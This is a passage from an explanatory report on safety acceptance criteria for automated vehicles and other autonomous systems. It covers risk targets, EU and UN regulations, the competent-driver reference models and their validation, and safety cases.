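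The last step also relies on a statistical model. The standard's example uses the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events are independent and happen at a constant average rate. If a camera triggers false braking mostly when the sun is low, the rate is not constant, and a test under cloud will make the system look safer than it is.

### Adding up the risk

Risk analysts can also build a rate from the situations that a vehicle is likely to meet. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the calculation in words. In symbols, for a list of separate scenarios, it is

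$$R = \sum_i e_i\, p_i\, s_i$$

where $e_i$ is the exposure, or how often scenario $i$ occurs, $p_i$ is the probability that it ends in a crash, and $s_i$ is the severity of that crash. The sum runs over all scenarios in the operational design domain. If exposure is measured per hour and severity in deaths per crash, $R$ is the expected number of deaths per hour.

Suppose that an invented driverless taxi faces only three dangerous scenarios:

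| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Deaths per crash | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes hard | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| An oncoming car crosses into the taxi's lane | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.1 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The total is $8 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, or eight per 100 million hours, which is just below a target of $10^{-7}$. Hard braking by the car in front causes about 80 per cent of the taxi's crashes but only an eighth of the deaths. A company that counted deaths rather than crashes would therefore work on avoiding pedestrians instead of on following distances. In a district where pedestrians step out twice as often, the total would rise to $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ and the same taxi would miss the target.

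Although the arithmetic is easy, the inputs are hard to obtain. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which published guidance for manufacturers in 2024, notes that crash databases are difficult to break down by the conditions in which a particular system will operate. The databases also record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe crashes.

The JRC describes combining the risks from different scenarios into a total, but warns against simply adding up the risks that remain after a system has met its other requirements. Those risks tend to arise in rare conditions. A scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum, so an incomplete list makes a system look safer than it is. If two scenarios overlap, such as "pedestrian at night" and "pedestrian in rain", the sum may count some crashes twice.

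### The European Union's indicative rate

European law contains a numerical target for driverless vehicles, but manufacturers don't have to use it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain approval, defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition is more concrete than ISO's appeal to societal moral concepts.

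Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives the validation targets from them. It must take into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the technology, where these are available. A footnote gives an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

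At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles operating ten hours a day would kill three or four people a year. The invented minibus service would miss the target even with its extra camera, at $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Aviation's target for all aircraft systems together is also $10^{-7}$ per hour, but that is a rate of accidents, not deaths. Each accident may kill a hundred people or more, so the two targets don't represent the same level of safety.

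*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left point 7.1.1 and its footnote unchanged. The amendment mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. For that use, the approval authority sets the pass-fail criteria for the tests, but the manufacturer still defines the overall acceptance criteria.

### Who bears the risk

Average risk can fall even as the risk to some people rises. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and that driverless cars would kill 40 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but twice as many cyclists would die, and cyclists don't get the benefit of riding in the cars.

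Defenders of numerical targets reply that regulators can set more than one. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a provision requiring evidence that the vehicles will not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The driverless cars in the example would fail if "meeting a cyclist" were one of the scenarios. The regulation also forbids prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it.

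This reply works, but a strict scenario-by-scenario rule would keep the driverless cars off the road even though they would save 20 lives a year. The rule's results also depend heavily on how the manufacturer divides up the scenarios. A broad scenario such as "crossing traffic" can hide the risk to cyclists in another average, while a narrow one such as "cyclist crossing at dusk in rain" may have too few past crashes for a useful comparison.

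The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argued in its comments on the draft regulation that the planned tests focused too much on other vehicles and too little on pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and people on e-scooters. It also considered the speeds assumed for pedestrians and cyclists too low. The final regulation still requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a clearly visible crossing cyclist only if the cyclist is crossing at 15 km/h or less. ETSC also wanted the safety level to account for serious injuries as well as deaths, which the indicative rate does not do.

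### Who chooses the benchmark

The minibus example also supports a second objection, that whoever chooses the benchmark largely decides the result. The town could approve the service by comparing it with private cars or reject it by comparing it with other minibuses, without any change to the vehicles. Under the EU regulation, the company seeking approval is the first to choose the benchmark.

ETSC objected to this arrangement. It accepted that approval authorities would check the manufacturer's criteria, but argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and leave manufacturers to show that they meet it. It gave the example of valet parking, where a manufacturer that took its benchmark from decades-old national accident data for several types of vehicle could make car parks more dangerous. ETSC wanted recent data for the same kind of service and place, and a required level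 of safety above the current one.

Defenders of numerical targets usually argue that every method of approval involves such a choice, and that a number at least makes it visible. Betschinske and colleagues describe a process in which engineers document a traceable benchmark for each hazardous behaviour, so an authority can ask why they chose it and repeat the calculation with another. This is an advantage over an unstated standard, but it helps only if the authority has the data and is willing to object. The JRC recommends that national authorities give manufacturers more traffic data so that comparisons reflect current safety where the vehicles will operate.

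A benchmark can also become outdated. ETSC wanted regular reviews to make the standard stricter, and the JRC suggests that raising the acceptance criteria over time may be good practice. The FAA has kept the same probabilities since the 1970s, though it uses them alongside engineering judgement and a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

Accident statistics also include crashes caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A driverless car could have a better record than the average vehicle and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Manufacturers are supposed to consider careful drivers where data exist, but the JRC acknowledges that the indicative rate of $10^{-7}$ does not account for them.

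## The case for matching a competent human

Some lawyers and regulators would use that sober, attentive person as the standard. On this view, a driverless car passes if it avoids every crash that a competent and careful driver would have avoided, even if it has crashes that such a driver could not have prevented. Because the standard applies to individual situations, an authority can use it before the cars have driven far enough to produce a crash rate.

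The standard is also familiar to British courts, which have long experience of deciding careless driving cases. The law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what people expect of a competent and careful driver. *Connected and automated mobility 2025*, an earlier UK government paper, lists a similar test recommended by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. Someone who had just taken over from an automated system would have a defence to a driving offence if they had driven as well as one could reasonably expect of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances.

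Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the standard to the vehicles themselves. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes to set the standard at "equivalent". The pending UN Regulation 185 has the same minimum, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

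In six workshops held for the UK government, members of the public gave the benchmark moderate support, which grew once they understood that it demanded better than average driving. They also found its wording somewhat ambiguous. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured the benchmark and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents thought it too low, while others doubted that self-driving vehicles could meet it.

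### From a legal phrase to a simulation

UN Regulation 157 defines a competent human in terms a computer can calculate. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along its lane. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and a later version allows up to 130 km/h.

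Some of its requirements are fixed limits. In the 2021 text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. In some cases, the car must also avoid a vehicle that cuts in. One condition is that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where the text doesn't specify the conditions, the car must minimise the risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

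To show what such a driver could do, the regulation includes two reference driver models, which describe a driver mathematically. They cover three kinds of event on a motorway: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how engineers use a model of this kind:

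1. They take traffic data and work out which speeds, gaps and other values are reasonably foreseeable.
2. They generate specific test cases from those ranges.
3. They simulate the reference driver in each case. If the reference driver avoids a crash, the case is preventable.
4. They put the automated system through the same cases and check whether it avoids the preventable crashes.

Wang and colleagues take "careful" in the standard to mean recognising a risk in time, and "competent" to mean having the skill to deal with it. Routine traffic rarely demands a driver's full skill, so they recommend building reference models from the performance of skilled drivers in critical situations. If the reference driver is too careful, a car that matches that driver may be too cautious to be useful.

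### The reaction-time model

One of the two models comes from Japan and represents a driver with a fixed reaction time. Its developers had trained drivers perform emergency stops and used the results to set the parameters. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, give the values for a cut-in:

- The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres to either side of the centre of its lane without causing a reaction.
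- When it leaves this wandering zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The time to collision is the distance between the cars divided by the speed at which the distance is shrinking.
- The braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and then stays constant.

Suppose a slower car starts to cut in, and the car behind is closing on it at 10 m/s. During the 1.15 seconds of perception and delay, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. As braking builds up, the closing speed falls to 7.72 m/s and the gap shrinks by about another 5.5 metres. Full braking removes the remaining closing speed in another 3.9 metres. The model therefore avoids a crash only if the gap is more than about 21 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone.

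More generally, if the other car keeps a constant speed, the smallest sufficient gap is

$$g_{\min} = v\left(\tau + \frac{T}{2}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{bT^2}{24}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\tau$ the total delay before braking, $T$ the time in which the braking builds up and $b$ the full braking. The formula applies as long as the 2-second condition doesn't delay the braking further.

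An extra 0.25 seconds of reaction time moves the boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes by 2.5 metres, to about 23.5 metres. An automated car that crashes after a cut-in at 22 metres fails under the published parameters, because the reference driver would have avoided the crash. With the slower reference driver, the same crash would count as unpreventable. The calculation is exact, but two drivers whose reaction times differ by a quarter of a second could both reasonably be called competent.

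The 2-second condition also makes the model driver crash at closing speeds above about 26 m/s (93 km/h), however large the initial gap, because braking that starts 2 seconds before the collision is then too late. A careful person who saw a very slow car far ahead would brake earlier.

### The fuzzy model

The other model is meant to represent a driver who anticipates trouble. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this situation is dangerous" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model first checks whether the other car's predicted path will cross the driver's and whether the cars will be too close when it does. If so, it calculates one value for how far the situation has departed from careful, defensive driving and another for how close it is to an imminent crash.

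While the imminent-crash value is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the other value, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². For example, it brakes at 2 m/s² when the other value is 0.5. Once the imminent-crash value rises above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

The graded response brakes less hard than the reaction-time model's emergency stop, but starting earlier can more than make up for it. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² instead of 7.6 takes about one more metre, while starting a second earlier saves ten. The graded response also avoids treating a slight risk like an emergency. Deciding what counts as a slight risk is harder, because cars often drift a little without changing lane.

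### Comparing the models with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested whether the two models behave like competent and careful people when a crash is close. They used data from the SHRP2 study, which recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers for up to three years. A search of the data for cut-ins found 685 events. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of them and kept 51, excluding those in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted or faced no real danger. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because of poor or obstructed video, which left 38 near-crashes.

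For each event, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path by drawing boxes around it in the video from the volunteer's car. They then ran a counterfactual simulation, which replays a real event with one thing changed. They removed the volunteer's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until one of the models triggered the brakes. The other car followed its original path. In other simulations with no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

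| Outcome in 38 near-crashes | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

The reaction-time model braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human drivers in the 34 events in which it responded. The fuzzy model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five events. The medians differ by 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres at the closing speed in the example above. The regulation's two models of the same competent driver can therefore differ by more than half the gap at issue.

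In all three of the reaction-time model's crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. In an invented example, a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it is about 0.1 metres over the marking when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over. The model's delay is the same in both cases, but Olleja and colleagues expect people to react faster when a situation is more urgent. In the study, 63 per cent of the human drivers started braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, whereas the model did so in 35 per cent of the events.

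The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. An overly cautious reference driver can make a test unfair. Suppose a car drifts slightly, returns to its path and then swerves across two seconds later. A simulated driver that braked at the harmless drift will have enough room when the swerve comes. The test will then count the crash as preventable, although a competent person might have had no reason to slow down in time.

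Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reaction-time model seems neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be overly careful. They take no position on whether regulations should include such models, but argue that if regulations do, the models need to be substantially better. Their criticism of the reaction-time model is serious because a car could match it and still crash where ordinary drivers do not.

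The human drivers' perfect record is partly due to the researchers' choice of near-crashes, which are by definition crashes that somebody avoided. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Only three of the original 685 events were crashes, which is less than half a per cent, while the reaction-time model crashed in 8 per cent of the 38 events. The comparison is rough because the 38 were more dangerous as a group than the 685. The volunteers' competence is also unclear. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and a careful driver might have avoided some of the near-crashes by slowing down sooner. The study gives good evidence that the two models differ from these drivers, but weaker evidence about how an ideal driver would behave.

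### Everyday traffic and newer models

The JRC had already compared the models in ordinary traffic, using drone recordings of German motorways (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*). In many events, the fuzzy model braked for vehicles in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. Everyday traffic can reveal this kind of unnecessary braking, but it contains few emergencies, so it can't show whether a model would avoid a crash as a skilled person would. The near-crash study fills part of that gap. Olleja and colleagues want future tests to include actual crashes too, to show the limits of human ability.

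Researchers have proposed several improvements. A simple one is to consider the other car's sideways speed as well as its position, so that the simulated driver reacts earlier to a fast cut-in. Another replaces the single trigger with evidence accumulation, in which signs of danger add up over time until the simulated driver reacts. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has developed a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Its simulated driver reacts when traffic develops differently from what it expected, so the reaction time depends on how the situation unfolds, whereas the regulation fixes it at 1.15 seconds.

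According to Olleja's *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), the two original Regulation 157 models are still the only reference driver models that any regulation cites, at least in Europe. Officially, they provide only "guidance" on which crashes are preventable. Olleja warns that the meaning of "guidance" is unclear, so manufacturers may treat beating the models as proof that their system is good enough.

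### More than one way to meet the standard

In May 2026 the UK proposed an amendment that would leave the method more open. It applied to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which explains how to use the new UN rules on automated driving. The document comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the drafting of vehicle regulations. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach, which assesses how the vehicle drives.

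A revised proposal in July, also published by UNECE, described the human standard as a "technology-neutral comparator". It did not presume that any one approach was better, and it allowed manufacturers to combine several. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group planned to submit the guidance in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027.

Britain's consultation favours a standard based on driving behaviour. The UK government groups the behaviour of a careful and competent driver under five themes: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. To assess automated vehicles, two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping and defines a careful and competent driver as someone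 who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British government also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft, partly because it would require a large amount of evidence and reliable local benchmarks were lacking. Assessing behaviour avoids this difficulty because an examiner can see a vehicle follow too closely even if no crash results. The workshop participants also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour and rarely mentioned statistics.

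The drawback is a less definite boundary between pass and fail. The British draft requires vehicles to "maintain safe margins" in bad weather without giving a distance. Two examiners may disagree about whether a margin was safe, while two engineers who run the reaction-time model with the same inputs will get the same answer. If each manufacturer also chooses its own method, two cars that behave the same way could receive different verdicts. An authority can limit this by asking each manufacturer to explain its choice, as it can with a numerical benchmark.

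### Soldiers and pilots

Armed forces already have standards for how well a person must perform a task. The US Army typically writes a training requirement as a task, the conditions in which a soldier performs it and the standard the soldier must reach. Testers can keep all three and replace the soldier with a machine. For example, if a hypothetical standard required pilots to land a helicopter within two metres of a marked point in winds of up to 20 knots, an autonomous helicopter could take the same test with the same pass mark.

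This works for skills that a test can measure, but qualified pilots also need judgement. Donald Costello's University of Maryland dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (2020), examines this problem. When the US Navy clears an aircraft for flight, its engineers certify that a qualified pilot can use it safely. A commanding officer separately decides whether the pilot is qualified, based largely on trust in how the pilot will handle the unexpected. With no pilot on board, the engineers would have to certify the autonomous system's judgement as well as the aircraft.

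Suppose an autonomous helicopter lands accurately in every planned test and then has to land on loose snow, which its developers did not anticipate. A pilot who saw the rotor blowing up a blinding cloud might break off the landing and choose another site, but the helicopter might carry on and crash. A pass mark for accurate landings would not reveal this weakness.

Testers could examine part of this judgement in simulation by degrading the helicopter's sensors step by step until it could no longer detect its surroundings well enough to make a sound decision. A commander could then rely partly on that measured limit rather than entirely on trust, though only for the tasks and sensors simulated.

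### Different mistakes

People and machines make different mistakes. A human driving test can be short because the examiner can take a lot for granted. A learner who drives well for 40 minutes will also recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, even if none appeared during the test. The examiner can't assume the same of software, because a hypothetical vision system that stops at a certain shade of red could pass the learner's test and then drive past a faded stop sign. The UK government accepts that automated vehicles may behave differently from people and introduce different risks, especially in mixed traffic.

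Defenders reply that such a failure still counts as a failure under the human standard, because a competent driver would stop at the faded sign. This answers the objection to the standard itself, but testers then have much more work to do, since they must look for mistakes that no licensed driver would make. The two models in Regulation 157 are of little use for this because they cover three kinds of event and can only brake.

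Machines can also do better than people. Suppose an automated car has the same brakes as the car in the reaction-time model but starts braking after 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15. In the cut-in example, it needs a gap of only about 12.5 metres. If the gap is between 12.5 and 21 metres, the car could avoid a crash that the reference driver could not, yet under the standard, crashing would not count as a failure.

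Several respondents in Britain considered the standard unambitious for similar reasons. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay vehicles that would already make the roads safer. The argument about delay is reasonable. The lack of a definition is easier to fix, at least for cut-ins, because regulators could shorten the model's reaction time. The model would then no longer describe a human driver, so regulators would have to justify the new number in some other way.

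Comparing a system with human drivers also requires good data on human driving. techUK, a trade association, told the government that the available data are limited and don't relate to particular operational design domains. It added that the meaning of "careful and competent" may vary between jurisdictions. The safety charity RoSPA warned that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Simulating one scenario at a time avoids some of this averaging. The British draft also requires data from comparable places and from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules, but these data still have to be collected.

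### Missions that no person performs

Some autonomous systems do work that no human does, so there is no competent human to compare them with. The underwater vehicle, for example, finds obstacles by sonar as it moves through a survey area, which no diver does.

Testers can still compare individual decisions. They could give ten experienced operators the vehicle's sonar data, position estimate and fuel level, and ask whether to continue to the waypoint or turn back. If nine would turn back, a vehicle that does the same has met a human standard. If the operators split evenly, testers should probably accept either decision. The designers of the fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system used a related method when they measured how late pilots were willing to pull up.

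The standard of a competent human is harder to apply when the work exceeds what any person could do. Suppose a program directs 200 search drones and changes their routes several times a second. An expert could review any one of those changes afterwards, but no person could have made them all in real time. The standard therefore gives no benchmark for the swarm as a whole. Its developers would need to base the pass-fail limit on something else, such as the distance between drones or the rate at which they injure people.

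## The case for a reviewed safety argument instead of a single line

Following distances, death rates and reference drivers each measure one part of safety, and many safety engineers doubt that any one of them is enough to decide whether a system should operate. A driverless car could meet its target for deaths and still roll through stop signs, or keep its distance from every vehicle it detects but fail to detect cyclists. These engineers want the developer to explain in writing why the system is safe enough, and independent experts to look for gaps in the explanation before approval and again as reports come in once the system is in service.

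A written explanation can also cover machines with no human counterpart, such as the 200-drone swarm, because the developers can still describe what could go wrong and what they have done about it.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes a method for writing one, called SACE. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that ties each safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment".

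The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this robot is sufficiently safe to work in this building". Nobody can test that directly, so the developers divide it into narrower claims until a test, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. Under SACE, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers define the operating context, which consists of the ODD, the tasks that the system performs by itself and the scenarios it is likely to meet. They then argue separately that the system is safe inside this context and that it stays safe if it ends up outside.
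2. They list the hazardous scenarios. Each entry combines a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system, because the same situation may be harmless if the system decides differently.
3. They write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave so that these scenarios don't cause harm.
4. They show that the design satisfies the concept, first for the whole system and then for its parts. At each level they also look for new hazards that the design itself has introduced.

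The developers must also address reasons to doubt their argument. They may have good evidence that a system handles all 80 hazardous scenarios on their list, but the list may be missing 10 others. SACE therefore marks the points in the argument where developers must justify their confidence. To justify the list of scenarios, they might ask experienced people to review it and compare it with records from systems already in use. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no list for a city street can be complete, so they want developers to miss as few scenarios as possible and the system to adapt safely to some of those they miss.

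SACE does not settle how safe a system has to be. Developers who use it still need an acceptance criterion from outside, such as a target rate or a human benchmark. Hawkins and colleagues consider this criterion extremely challenging to define. People may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from a conventional one, and autonomy introduces new risks that somebody has to weigh against its benefits.

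### An office delivery robot

One of the machines in SACE's examples is a robot that carries small packages around an office while staff load and unload it. Suppose that the developer of such a robot wants to show that it is safe enough to work on one floor during office hours. The building's owner will accept a harmless bump now and then, but not a collision that could knock someone over. A shortened safety case might contain these claims:

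| Claim | Evidence | Threshold | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop before it hits someone walking round a blind corner | Braking tests and a survey of every corner | At most 0.5 m/s near corners, with at least 1.5 m of visible path | The person may be running |
| The robot detects walls and doors | Trial runs in every corridor | Stops at least 0.3 m away | Some doors may be glass |
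| The load never weakens the brakes too much | Braking tests with a full tray | Does not move with more than 10 kg on board | The built-in scale may drift |
| The robot does not obstruct an evacuation | Fire drills | Leaves the corridor within 10 seconds of the alarm | The alarm signal may not reach the robot |

The first claim corresponds to a SACE scenario in which a robot and a member of staff approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.225 metres in the 0.7 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.05 metres in that time. Together they cover about 1.28 metres, so 1.5 metres of visible path is enough. If the robot took the corner at 1.5 m/s, they would cover almost 4 metres before it stopped.

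However, if someone is running at 3 m/s, even the slow robot needs about 2.3 metres, so the claim fails. The developer might add a warning chime before each corner, or show by experiment that a collision with the robot at that speed would not knock anyone over. The reviewers then have to judge whether that answer is good enough, because the stopping calculation can't determine it.

Hawkins and colleagues themselves raise a doubt about glass. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent door, so an ODD description that lists only "doors" omits an important detail. The developer could put film on the glass doors or exclude the corridors that have them.

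The safety argument also has to stay true after approval. Suppose three months later somebody puts a tall cabinet beside a corner and the visible path shrinks to 1.1 metres. The injury rate is still zero, but the argument relied on 1.5 metres. The developer must reopen the argument and either have the cabinet moved or lower the speed limit at that corner. At 0.3 m/s, the robot and a walking person need only about 0.86 metres of visible path.

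Every claim in the table contains a threshold, and a runtime monitor could enforce some of these thresholds. A safety case therefore still has pass-fail lines, but it also records why each line is where it is and which assumptions, if wrong, would require moving it.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules voted for two sets of rules that centre on safety cases, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, had described the drafts to the forum in March. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), he explained that they relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on three other things:

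- A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a manufacturer manages safety throughout the life of a vehicle, from development to use on the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- The safety case must show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also has to show that the simulations it relies on are credible.
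- In-service monitoring and reporting obliges the manufacturer to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns. The vehicles must carry equipment that records the necessary data.

The rules contain requirements for driving, but most are general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes one requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and another that it aim to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements, though some of the details include fixed values. GlobalAutoRegs lists late amendments that refer to deceleration limits and require vehicles to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.

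Frequency and severity, the basis of numerical risk targets, also matter when an authority has to interpret the text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, to judge whether a weakness in a vehicle's performance amounts to an unreasonable risk by analysing how often it occurs and how severe the consequences are.

The two sets of rules take effect in different ways because they belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, and its treaty provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals. According to the United Nations, the regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption unless enough parties object by the end of January 2027. It does not then take effect in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't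 apply it yet.

Global Technical Regulation 26 is already on the UN's register. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Each party must now decide whether and how to put it into national law, and may set stricter rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective, and a safety case fits that system poorly.

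The first workshop on implementing the two regulations, on 15 October 2026, was mostly about organisation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the workshop confirmed Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs and invited participants to submit questions. The drafting group had discussed more substantial problems in Sydney the week before. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or even remove the section on assessment.

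Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Such systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may find it hard to reproduce a decision or trace the cause of a crash. A safety case is also harder to write for these systems. Developers of a conventional system can argue separately that it detects pedestrians and that it brakes for those it has detected, but an end-to-end model may not have separate parts for detection and braking.

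The European Commission presented research in Sydney on measures that could give early warning of danger in service. The researchers tested several on the SHRP2 recordings of American drivers, which include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 0.5. A manufacturer could use such a measure to check whether the claims in its safety case still hold, but it would have to set another threshold, the distance at which to investigate.

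### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to the idea that an automated vehicle is safe enough once it reduces the total number of deaths. Philip Koopman is an engineer and William Widen a law professor. They argue that a vehicle must satisfy six criteria at the same time:

- It has a positive risk balance, in comparison with human drivers in similar conditions.
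- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians, children or road workers.
- It does not drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human driver.
- Its manufacturer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- It meets regulators' requirements for particular features and risks, and not only on average.
- It raises no unresolved problems of ethics or fairness.

The overall death rate is hard to rely on because it takes a very long time to measure and is easy to compare unfairly. American drivers cover about 74 million miles for every death. A new automated car in fair weather on empty streets has an advantage over the average American car, which is about 12 years old and is sometimes driven drunk or in snow. The type of road also matters. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type is about five times the rate on the safest.

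Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which one safety feature hides the harm done by another. Suppose that ordinary cars have 10 crashes per million miles. Adding automatic emergency braking lowers this to 8, but letting a computer drive the same car brings it back up to 9. The manufacturer can truthfully say that its automated car crashes 10 per cent less than the average car, but its customers would crash even less if they drove the car themselves. Something similar may already have happened, as Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall which estimated that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11 per cent more often with it on than with it off.

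The total also leaves out who dies and how. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, and every remaining death occurs because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. They think the public would accept neither outcome. The law wouldn't excuse a human driver in the second case, because courts decide guilt on the facts of the particular crash. Koopman and Widen point out that even saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide.

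Avoiding blame isn't enough either. In an example based on a real crash, a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding vehicle after predicting that it would slow down and turn. When the other driver went straight, the robotaxi stopped in that driver's lane and the vehicles collided. The company argued that the crash shouldn't count against its safety record because the other driver was more at fault. A careful driver would have waited, so Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to beat the human baseline both for crashes their vehicles cause and for all crashes.

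The six criteria, like a strict scenario-by-scenario rule, could keep a vehicle off the road even though it would save lives. Koopman and Widen reply that early estimates of lives saved are unreliable, and that the industry could lose the public's trust over avoidable deaths. The first point is strong, but the second is a prediction about public opinion, and much of the support for it comes from hypothetical cases.

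The criteria can also conflict. A car that stops fully at every stop sign obeys the law, but drivers who expect it to roll through may rear-end it more often. A manufacturer could explain in a safety case how it balanced obeying the law against avoiding crashes, and reviewers could disagree. With a checklist of six pass-fail items, the car would fail one of them.

### Certifying whole tasks

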